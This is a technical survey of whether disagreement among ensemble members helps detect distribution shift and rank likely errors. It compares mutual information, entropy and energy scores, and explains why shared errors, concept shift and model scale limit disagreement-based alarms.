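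## Does disagreement add anything to a single model's confidence?

Shifted images that make an ensemble's members disagree more usually make each member less confident too. Disagreement therefore helps a monitor only if it adds information to the members' own confidence, and in image classifiers it usually adds little. An ensemble detects unfamiliar images better than one network, but most of the gain comes from averaging the members' scores. Disagreement is most useful when the members are confident but contradict one another.

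### Inputs with equal average uncertainty

A common explanation for an ensemble's higher uncertainty on shifted data is that the training data no longer make the members agree there. Abe and colleagues tested this explanation. If it is right, members should disagree more on a shifted image than on a familiar one when the individual members are equally unsure about both.

They used ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles, each with five members of one architecture. Their shifted test sets were of three kinds:

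- CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new photographs that other researchers collected by the original datasets' procedures
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet
- CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain artificially corrupted images

Let u be the members' average quadratic uncertainty on an image and V the variance between members. V was higher overall on shifted images. Abe and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve for the expected variance at each level of u, g_S(u) for familiar images and g_T(u) for shifted ones, and measured the relative gap between the curves:

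$$d=\frac{\sum_u\bigl[g_T(u)-g_S(u)\bigr]}{\sum_u g_S(u)}$$

In their main examples the gap was about 1%. To test whether such gaps could arise by chance, they pooled familiar and shifted images, shuffled them 100 times and recomputed d each time. Many of the gaps were not significant. Mutual information gave the same result as variance.

Average disagreement can rise a lot even when the two curves are identical. Suppose V averages 0.01 on images that are easy for the members and 0.08 on images that are hard for them, whether or not the images are shifted. If 10% of familiar images are hard, average variance is 0.017. If 40% of shifted images are hard, it is 0.038, more than twice as much. But the members' own uncertainty already shows the increase in hard images.

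The consequence for detection follows from the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable a pair (u, V) is under the shift than without it:

$$\frac{p_T(u,V)}{p_S(u,V)}=\frac{p_T(u)}{p_S(u)}\cdot\frac{p_T(V\mid u)}{p_S(V\mid u)}$$

No detector that uses only u and V can outperform a threshold on this ratio. If V has the same distribution in both groups at each level of u, the last factor is 1 and V adds no information beyond u. Abe and colleagues' significance tests compare only the average of V at each level, but their histograms of the full distributions also looked very similar.

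In one exception, variance at a given u was clearly higher for a DenseNet-169 under the strongest Gaussian noise. Such exceptions occurred on artificial corruptions and did not recur consistently across networks or datasets, so Abe and colleagues gave more weight to the natural shifts. An operator who expects sensor noise has reason to give the exceptions more weight.

A Gaussian process can pass this test. Abe and colleagues fitted one to 25 points between 0 and 5, and its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, even at points with the same noise level as points inside the range. They therefore caution against treating ensemble members as true samples from a Bayesian posterior.

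### One larger network instead of several

Variance between members has an exact meaning for accuracy of probabilities. The Brier score B(p, y) is the squared distance between a prediction and the vector that has 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the others, so lower is better. For any input,

$$B(\bar p,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}B(p_m,y)-V$$

If two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class in a two-class problem, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. Their averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18. The improvement of 0.08 equals V, the variance of the members' predictions summed over both classes. V therefore measures how much ensembling improves on the average member's Brier score for a given input.

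Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble and a single larger network improve predictions on the same inputs. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both were 94.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10.1 the ensemble was 86.1% accurate and the wide network 86.3%. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved the Brier score over one ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, as high as one would expect between two ensembles, or two single networks, of matched performance. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement estimates the gain from more capacity, which a single larger network can also supply.

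A comparison of hundreds of models on familiar and shifted data found that, among single networks, accuracy on the original test set closely predicts accuracy on a shifted one. Ensembles followed the same trend, as did mixtures of different architectures, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble. The result also held for the Brier score and log-likelihood. On one of the three main pairs of datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had a somewhat lower expected calibration error than the trend predicts.

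The 2019 benchmark seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' findings, since doubling the filters of a plain network did not help under medium or heavy corruption. But the larger network in that benchmark was not chosen to match the ensemble's accuracy, as it was in Abe and colleagues' work. They also grant that training a single network as good as an ensemble is not always straightforward, while ensembling reliably improves on its members. So an ensemble may still be the easier way to get better uncertainty, even if a single network can provide it too.

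### Mutual information against entropy and energy

Xia and Bouganis tested disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar images. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to separate images of those classes from nine other sets, which ranged from similar ImageNet classes and iNaturalist photographs to colonoscopy frames and random noise.

Besides entropy and mutual information, they tested the *energy score*, which uses the logits v_c before the softmax step:

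$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{v_c}$$

A higher energy indicates a less familiar input. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (10, 2) and (3, −5) both give the first class a probability of 99.97%. The energies of these two outputs are about −10 and −3, because energy also depends on the overall size of the logits. For an ensemble, Xia and Bouganis averaged the members' energies.

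The table gives results in percent. The means cover all nine sets.

| Score | Networks | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | FPR95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 86.0 | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| Energy | 1 | 88.6 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| Predictive entropy | 5 | 88.2 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Average member entropy | 5 | 88.1 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 90.1 |
| Averaged energy | 5 | 90.2 | 43.4 | 40.1 |

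Mutual information from five networks did worse than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was close to the 95% expected from random guessing, although its AUROC was 82.0%. Predictive entropy, the sum of mutual information and average member entropy, had a slightly worse mean FPR95 than average member entropy alone.

A single network's energy score beat every score that uses the five networks' probabilities. The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks, except on ImageNet classes similar to the known ones. There, averaged energy had a lower AUROC than average member entropy (77.6% against 79.8%) and almost the same FPR95, about 80%.

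Like Abe and colleagues, Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information was much the same for familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member entropy. Mutual information was slightly higher for photographs of textures, where predictive entropy did outperform average member entropy.

On small images, the contrast between mutual information and entropy may be weaker. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tested ensembles with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. For singular value ensembles, mean mutual information was 3.4 times as high on the unfamiliar images as on the familiar ones, and mean entropy was 3.0 times as high. For a deep ensemble, mean mutual information was 3.2 times as high. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean better detection, because detection also depends on how widely the scores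 vary within each dataset.

### Uncertain members have little room to disagree

Xia and Bouganis explain the weakness of mutual information by the high average entropy of unfamiliar images. Predictive entropy cannot exceed ln C, so the split of total uncertainty implies

$$I\le\ln C-\bar H$$

With 200 classes, ln C is 5.30, so members with an average entropy of 5 nats can have a mutual information of at most 0.30 nats. Mutual information shrinks well before the members' entropy reaches ln C. In the earlier two-member examples, members that preferred opposite classes had far less mutual information at 60/40 than at 99/1. Even at 80/20 against 20/80, it is only 0.193 nats, less than a third of its value at 99/1.

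Mutual information is low both when all members are confident and agree and when all are unsure, so an easy familiar image and a confusing unfamiliar one can get similar values. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, the members were unsure about the unfamiliar images, so average entropy succeeded in detecting them while mutual information failed.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. This dataset contains images from outside the known classes, chosen because a trained ResNet made confident predictions on them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were more confident on these images than on other unfamiliar ones, which allowed them to contradict one another. They cite a similar case in machine translation, where models sometimes copy an unfamiliar sentence with high confidence instead of translating it, and disagreement measures detected the problem.

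Disagreement can add information when confident ensemble members contradict one another. Average member entropy is then as low as on an easy image, and no single network's confidence reveals the problem, but mutual information and predictive entropy both do.

### The ensemble as a vote of imperfect detectors

If disagreement itself is a weak score, something else must explain why the ensemble outperforms one network. Xia and Bouganis treat each member as a detector that uses the entropy of its own predictions to classify inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. The five detectors make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores corrects some of the mistakes, just as averaging class probabilities corrects some wrong classifications.

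To formalize this, they rescale each member's score into a probability that the input is unfamiliar. Suppose two members give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their log losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The average probability, 0.6, has a loss of 0.511. As with class probabilities, the loss of the average probability is never higher than the average loss.

If this explanation is right, averaging should also improve other scores. It did for the energy score, whose mean FPR95 fell from 47.7% for one network to 43.4% for five. The members still have to differ, because averaging five identical detectors would change nothing. But averaging uses those differences to correct errors, so a monitor does not need to measure them.

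### Ranking a model's mistakes

Operators need to detect images from unknown classes, but they also want to know which predictions on known classes are likely to be wrong. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the two tasks have different ideal scores. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of the input's probability density in the new data to its density in the old. The ideal score for rejecting the riskiest predictions is the total expected loss, which includes both unavoidable loss and loss that a better model could avoid. Disagreement estimates at most the avoidable part.

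Results from thyroid ultrasound fit this analysis. Sadib and colleagues ranked their ensemble's predictions on the original dataset by uncertainty, then measured the error rate among the least uncertain predictions, averaged over every possible cut-off. This average, where lower is better, was 0.045 for mutual information, 0.036 for variance and 0.031 for the top probability of the averaged prediction. They also built a triage rule from each score, setting the thresholds the same way each time. The rule based on mutual information wrongly suggested no biopsy for 0.39% of malignant nodules, compared with 0.14% for the rule based on the top probability. The two rules sent similar shares of images to a radiologist, 31% and 32%.

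Part of the reason may be how mutual information weights differences. When members differ only slightly, with variance σ_c² in the probability of class c,

$$I\approx\frac12\sum_{c}\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\bar p(c)}$$

Differences between small probabilities therefore raise mutual information more. If two members put the chance of malignancy at 1% and 7%, mutual information is 0.013 nats. If they put it at 47% and 53%, the variance is the same but mutual information is only 0.002. The averaged probability is 4% in the first case and 50% in the second, so the case with the clearer prediction has the higher mutual information. With the thresholds that Sadib and colleagues used, between 0.007 and 0.011, the uncertainty check alone would have stopped the first case and passed the second. Their rule caught cases like the second with a separate limit on the averaged probability.

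The choice between mutual information and variance does not always matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the members' probabilities, for both an ensemble and a Bayesian network. The two measures ranked test samples similarly, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.86 and 0.98, and showed the same pattern of changes in uncertainty on perturbed data.

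### What variance measures in very large models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) provide a theoretical counterpart to Abe and colleagues' finding about capacity. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, they study *overparameterized* models, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit the training data exactly. They analyse random feature regression, in which a network's hidden units are random and fixed, and only the last layer is trained. Ensemble members differ in their random units, much as members of a deep ensemble differ in their starting weights.

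They prove that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, h_∞. The variance between members h at an input x is then

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)]=\mathbb E\bigl[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\bigr]$$

This is the expected squared change in a member's prediction if the member were infinitely wide, which does not in general measure how little information the data provide about x.

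In one special case it is both. If the hidden features behave like independent Gaussian variables, then with N training examples and D hidden units,

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)]=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

Here r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, which grows away from the training data, and ‖h_∞‖² is a constant that measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model. The ensemble variance therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the posterior variance, but its size depends on D. With 1,000 training examples, increasing D from 2,000 to 10,000 hidden units divides the variance by nine without any new data, so an alarm threshold does not carry over to a larger network. With more realistic ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the variance also differed substantially from r²(x) in how it changed across inputs.

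Unlike these models, deep networks also learn their hidden features. But Dern and colleagues found similar behaviour in small neural networks trained on housing data, where an ensemble had about the same error as a single network with the same total number of parameters.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) supports the older reading, in which disagreement reflects a shortage of data. It proves that the mutual information of a Bayesian posterior shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The proof assumes that the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around one set of weights, as it does in classical statistics with many examples per parameter. Overparameterized networks do not obviously meet that condition, so the two results can both be true.

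### How separate are the two parts of uncertainty?

Logging mutual information beside average member entropy is worthwhile only if the two behave differently. Researchers call them *entangled* when they rise and fall together. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimates also predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones. According to Paplhám and colleagues, Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two kinds of estimate in a 2024 benchmark of nineteen methods and concluded that both capture the same thing.

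Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities may be correlated as well, for instance if a model errs mostly on ambiguous images. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, whose roughly 50 human labels per CIFAR-10 test image show how ambiguous each image is. The unavoidable and avoidable parts of the loss had a rank correlation of 0.87. On two other datasets, the total loss and its avoidable part ranked images quite differently, so separate estimates could have helped. But the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than the better of the two alone.

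Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) measured entanglement in regression in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from known random processes, so they could calculate the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They define excess entanglement as the correlation between a method's estimates of the two minus the correlation between their true values. The result depends on whether epistemic uncertainty is defined as only the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data, or also includes the gap between the model's prediction and the best one available from the data.

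| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Excess, spread only | Excess, spread plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.34 |

By the first definition, the ensemble's two estimates were slightly less correlated than the true values. The estimates are easier to separate in regression than in classification because each network outputs its noise estimate separately from its prediction. Networks can have high noise estimates and still predict very different values, whereas in a classifier high average entropy limits disagreement.

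Wizgall and colleagues also found a shift that disagreement detected better than other scores did. They trained models to predict the quality of white wine and tested whether uncertainty could pick out red wines. Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, and simple distance from the training data separated them with an AUROC of 98.2%, against 96.8% for the ensemble's disagreement. The researchers then compared only red and white wines at matched distances, so that the reds differed mainly in their combinations of features. On these wines, the ensemble scored highest at 66.6%, while SNGP scored 54.7%. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart reached 95.4%, so the ensemble missed most of the available signal. The comparison covers only estimates of epistemic uncertainty, so it does not show whether the members' own noise estimates would have done as well.

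Disagreement also did well in medical image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 valid combinations of four ways of modelling ambiguity in the data and five ways of treating uncertainty about the model. They used lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina. The shifts were artificial for the scans and came from different cameras for the photographs.

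One study compared the score that theory recommends for each task with a rival score. For detecting shifted images, theory recommends mutual information, and the rival was average member entropy. The recommended score did better for most models and tasks, unlike in Xia and Bouganis's test. Deep ensembles of ordinary networks ranked best overall, and ensembles clearly led at detecting shifts.

The result is limited evidence for logging disagreement. Average mutual information was less than a fifth of average member entropy for every method that had separate members, so predictive entropy was nearly the same as average member entropy. Multiplying mutual information by a constant before adding it to member entropy did not help. The segmentation study did not test energy scores, and its ranking of shifted images depended on how it combined pixel scores into one number per image. On lung scans,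 dividing by the length of the predicted outline worked best, because larger nodules have more uncertain pixels whether or not the scan has shifted.

### Which score to log

The averaged energy score has the best evidence for detecting objects from unknown classes. Xia and Bouganis tested it on inputs from such classes, so a team worried about changes to known classes, such as blur or new scanners, should first compare it with predictive entropy on examples of those changes. For ranking likely mistakes, the top probability or entropy of the averaged prediction is the better default. A team with only one network can log its energy and entropy and skip disagreement.

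If several members already run on each input, mutual information takes almost no extra compute and is worth logging alongside average member entropy. The two add up to predictive entropy, so logging them separately loses no information. High mutual information with low average member entropy identifies inputs on which members confidently contradict each other, which no single member's confidence reveals. Segmentation teams have more reason to test mutual information as a main alarm.

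A regression network that outputs one number per input has no confidence score to log, so the spread of the ensemble members' predictions may be the only signal of uncertainty. If each network also estimates the noise in the data, the monitor should record that estimate and the spread separately.

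## Why can members agree and all be wrong?

An alarm based on disagreement does not go off when every member makes the same mistake. Shared mistakes are common because members share their data, design and training procedure. The training procedure alone can decide whether members agree about an unfamiliar input, as a model with only two inputs shows.

### An input that was always zero in training

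Suppose a linear model predicts f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training example has x₂ = 0 and y = 2x₁. The second input could be a sensor that has always been off. Gradient descent on the squared error changes w₂ in proportion to

$$\sum_n\bigl(f(x_n)-y_n\bigr)\,x_{n,2}$$

This sum is zero because every x₂ is zero. Each member therefore learns w₁ = 2 and keeps its random initial value of w₂.

Now the sensor comes on and a new input is (1, 3), so a member predicts 2 + 3w₂. If the starting weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of α, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 3α. That is 0.3 when α is 0.1 and 3 when α is 1, although the training data are the same. The members disagree by the same amount whatever the sensor's true effect is, because the training data contain no information about it. If the sensor has no effect, the correct answer is 2 and the ensemble's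 average is about right. If each unit of x₂ adds 5, the correct answer is 17 and the average is wrong by about 15.

Weight decay removes the disagreement. With a penalty of (λ/2)w₂² in the loss and a learning rate of η, each training step multiplies w₂ by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, w₂ falls to 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. All members then predict almost exactly 2. This is right if the sensor is irrelevant, but if each unit of its reading adds 5 to the true value, every member is wrong by about 15.

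### Disagreement that reflects the training procedure

Robin Young proves a general version of the case without weight decay in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The theorem covers linear models with more weights than training examples, trained until they fit noiseless data exactly. The variance of the members' predictions at an input x is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$$

where P_N x is the part of x that lies in directions no training input occupied. In the sensor example this part is (0, 3), so the variance is 9α².

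If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance is τ²‖P_N x‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young checked the formula with 256-member ensembles of models with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance was correct only when α equaled τ.

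Such an ensemble could still work as an alarm, because its variance ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian variance. But the size of the variance has no meaning by itself, and a new initialization scheme would change it even if the data stayed the same. A team that changes the scheme has to reset its alarm threshold.

A second theorem covers the opposite case, where training has a single best solution and every member finds it. It applies most directly to networks trained across many related problems, such as models that learn a new task from examples in their input. In Young's example, all training inputs have x = 0, where each label is positive with probability 0.5. A hidden bit decides whether the label at x = 1 is positive with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The training data contain no information about the bit, so 50/50 is the best single prediction at x = 1.

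The uncertainty due to the hidden bit is 0.368 nats. If an ensemble sampled the Bayesian posterior, half its members would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1, giving a mutual information of 0.368 nats. But ordinary training pushes every member towards 0.5. In ensembles of eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

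In the sensor example, weight decay similarly makes one value of w₂ best for every member, although it is not part of the second theorem. Young's members all end at 50/50, so an alarm on their entropy would go off. But a classifier that does not use the sensor keeps whatever confidence its other inputs give it, so neither entropy nor disagreement would reveal the problem.

More data of the usual kind would not help in Young's example, because examples at x = 0 never reveal the bit. But after k labelled examples at x = 1, the uncertainty is at most 0.6^k nats, or 0.006 after ten. If only one training example in 10,000 comes from x = 1, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples. A team that wants to know whether a new kind of input is safe should therefore label some inputs of that kind.

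Practical ensembles fall between the cases the two theorems cover because their members train for a limited time from carefully scaled starting weights. Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network to each member, which is one way to deliberately keep the members different.

### Dead pixels

An accurate Bayesian method treats the unused sensor differently from both kinds of ensemble. The data don't constrain w₂, so its posterior equals its prior, and each sampled network gets a random value for it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, call an input that is always zero a dead pixel. The corner pixels of MNIST images are an example, since they are always black. The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy an exact linear relation, such as two neighbouring pixels always having the same value. In convolutional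 networks, the relation only has to hold within the image patches that the first layer reads.

In a linear model, the random weights widen the spread of predictions but leave their average unchanged. In a network with ReLU units, they can also shift the average. Suppose one unit receives a total input of 1 on a clean image. Noise then turns on a dead pixel, which adds 4 to that input in half of the sampled networks and subtracts 4 in the other half. The unit now outputs 5 or 0, which averages 2.5, and the change carries into the next layer. In a network trained with weight decay, the dead pixel's weight is close to zero, so the unit still outputs about 1.

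The effect on accuracy can be large. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. On clean images, the samples' averaged predictions were over five percentage points more accurate than those of an ordinarily trained network. On heavily pixelated images, they were 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. With a small fully connected network for digits, Bayesian sampling and ordinary training were about equally accurate on clean images (98.2% and 98.5%), but noise reduced their accuracy to 43.2% and 70.6%, respectively.

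A more direct test added noise to the digit images in chosen directions. Ordinary training was very robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, but Bayesian sampling was not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images varied most.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained with weight decay, which shrinks the unused weights. SWAG builds its Gaussian from weights at the end of training, after this shrinking has happened, and Monte Carlo dropout masks parts of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Training without weight decay was also fairly robust because the usual starting weights are small, but accuracy fell on most corruptions when Izmailov and colleagues increased them. The scale of the starting weights, which sets an ensemble's disagreement in Young's first theorem, therefore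 also affects how accurate its members are under the shift.

The paper measured accuracy, not disagreement. But disagreement should also rise when dead pixels become nonzero, because the random weights that make the average less accurate differ between sampled networks. A deployed network trained with weight decay mostly ignores those pixels. A monitor that sampled the posterior faithfully could therefore flag a change that the deployed model handles safely.

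Earlier experiments support this. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used the top probability of the averaged prediction to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did this better than an ensemble of 50 networks, with an AUROC of 88.1% against 85.3%. But on corrupted images it was consistently less accurate than the ensemble, and under heavy corruption it was less accurate than a single ordinary network.

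Ensemble members from the same training procedure as the deployed model are probably better at predicting its errors than accurate posterior samples, because they ignore the same inputs it does. But they also give no warning when one of those inputs turns out to matter.

### Errors that members share

Disagreement can reveal only the part of the error that differs between members. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, express this with the log loss. Let L̄ be the members' average loss, L_ens the loss of their combined prediction, and E the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Then

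$$\bar L-E=(\bar L-L_{\text{ens}})+(L_{\text{ens}}-E)$$

The first term on the right, which the paper calls the spread, is the gain from combining the members, and it is zero when they all agree. The second term is the error that remains after combining them, which disagreement does not measure. If the members' average loss is 1.5, the ensemble's is 1.4 and a perfect predictor's is 1.0, the avoidable error is 0.5, of which the spread is only 0.1.

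Limited capacity is one source of shared error. Suppose every member fits a straight line, and the true relation is y = x² for x between −1 and 1. With enough evenly spread data, each member learns the flat line y = 1/3, which is wrong by 2/3 at both ends. More data make the members agree more closely on the wrong line. Members with a more flexible design would avoid this error, but disagreement cannot reveal it when all members share the same design.

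Shared training data can also make members agree on a wrong answer. If the training set contains systematic labelling errors, every member learns them. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be confident about an airplane if the airplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs. All members that rely on those features will give the same answer. Feature collapse can also keep members from detecting an unfamiliar input, because they map it to nearly the same features as familiar ones. Vieira and colleagues found that message passing keeps the members of a graph-network ensemble close together even where their errors grow.

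Image classifiers often give confident answers to unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested how well scores such as top probability, entropy and energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images for 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average.

Research on large language models suggests that even separately built models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On data from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected from random choices among the wrong answers. Agreement on errors was higher for models that came from the same developer, had the same base architecture or were similar in size, and for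 more accurate models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. On its legal questions, models that answered wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote probably account for some of the gap between the vote and the best model. Members of a deep ensemble share one design and one training set, so they differ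 less from one another than these models did and probably share at least as many errors.

### A changed rule on unchanged inputs

Concept shift can make every member wrong at once without changing any of their predictions. Disagreement cannot detect this, and neither can any other score that depends only on the input and fixed weights, such as entropy, energy or feature density. An alarm based on such a score with a 5% false-positive rate will go off on 5% of batches whether accuracy is still 90% or has fallen to 50%.

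Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four monitors on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. The monitors tracked a credit model's scores, input features, prediction entropy and confidence. They responded when Solozobov artificially altered the inputs, and the measure of feature drift rose by up to 1.84. When Solozobov altered only the relation between inputs and outcomes, the readings did not change at all in any time window. The experiment did not include ensemble disagreement, but the same reasoning applies, because disagreement among trained models also depends only on the inputs.

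According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), unsupervised detectors assume that a change in the rule often comes with a change in the inputs. The assumption is reasonable for a pandemic, which changes both who visits a hospital and what their symptoms mean. It fails when a bank changes its definition of default but keeps the same customers.

Solozobov nevertheless lists disagreement between models as a way to detect concept drift, but notes that it misses cases where all the models degrade identically. This always happens with frozen models when their inputs don't change. Disagreement can reveal a changed rule if one of the models has since trained on newer labels, because that model will have learned the new rule while the deployed model still follows the old one. The warning then depends on the new labels, so it can't arrive before they do.

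### Larger models disagree less

Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow, even when they remain uncertain about the same things. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that mutual information collapsed in large models and sometimes also with little training data. The second result is especially hard to reconcile with the Bayesian interpretation, since uncertainty from lack of data should be highest when data are scarce.

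Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation based on averaging. If the members' probabilities for a class have variance σ², the averages of independent groups of M members have variance σ²/M, so the averages of two groups of 12 networks will differ much less than the predictions of two single networks. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of different sizes. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell towards zero on house numbers and became gradually worse at separating house numbers from familiar images.

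Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal parts and so behaves like an ensemble. In ensembles of ten small digit classifiers, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, both on ordinary digits and on pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. To support the hypothesis, Kirsch extracted ten different subnetworks from a single wide network and found that their mutual information was nearly as high as that of a full ensemble. This shows that a wide network can contain varied parts, but Kirsch acknowledges that other mechanisms could explain the fall in mutual information.

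Detection can improve even as disagreement falls. The wider digit classifiers were slightly better at separating digits from clothing, although their mutual information was lower. In a study of the limits of the entropy split, Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding back three classes as unfamiliar inputs. The larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting the held-back classes, despite having lower mutual information and lower average member entropy. In the largest networks, mutual information fell to about 20% of predictive entropy.

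Part of that fall comes from a mathematical limit on how much mutual information confident members can produce. Suppose four of five members are certain of class A and the fifth gives it 90% and class B 10%. The predictive entropy is 0.098 nats, of which 0.033 is mutual information. This is the most mutual information that five predictions over two classes can have at that predictive entropy. Ten members could reach 0.048 nats at the same predictive entropy if nine were certain of class A and one gave it 80%. The limit rises as the ensemble grows, and Christensen and colleagues found that mutual information made up a larger share of predictive entropy in larger ensembles.

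Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the trend by comparing pairs of language models of similar size on web text from August 2026. They fitted a power law in which the spread is proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters, and found γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. The shared error fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. The table shows what the fits imply for a tenfold increase in size. DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi are families of public models, and the researchers trained the character-level models themselves.

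| Model family | Fall in spread | Fall in shared error |
|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 17% | 32% |

As models get larger, the avoidable error therefore shrinks and disagreement reveals a growing share of it. If the spread were 10% of the avoidable error, a model 100 times larger would raise that share to about 14% at the exponents for DataDecide on C4. The estimated share depends on E, the loss of a perfect predictor, which nobody knows exactly. For some plausible values of E the share hardly grows, but the fall in spread does not depend on E.

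The same study measured the spread on shifted text, for which the 2019 benchmark had recorded only total uncertainty. The spread was higher, sometimes several times higher, on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs than on general web text. Among the larger public models, the spread was also better than a model's own entropy at predicting how far that model's predictions were from those of a stronger reference model. These results favour disagreement more than the image classifier results do, but the reference model may share some of the members' errors, and the test would not count those.

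If a team moves to a larger model and keeps its old threshold, the alarm may never go off, even if the new members rank unfamiliar inputs just as well.

### Members with a shared past

Members also agree more when they share part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models, made copies partway through, and continued training each copy on the same remaining data in a different order. If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, the share of the independent runs' spread that the copies lost was approximately

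$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Ensemble members that share the first half of training before splitting lose about 63% of the spread. Because the exponent is below 1, sharing even the first 2.5% of training loses 17%. For independent runs, changing the data order as well as the starting weights added only about 4% to the spread.

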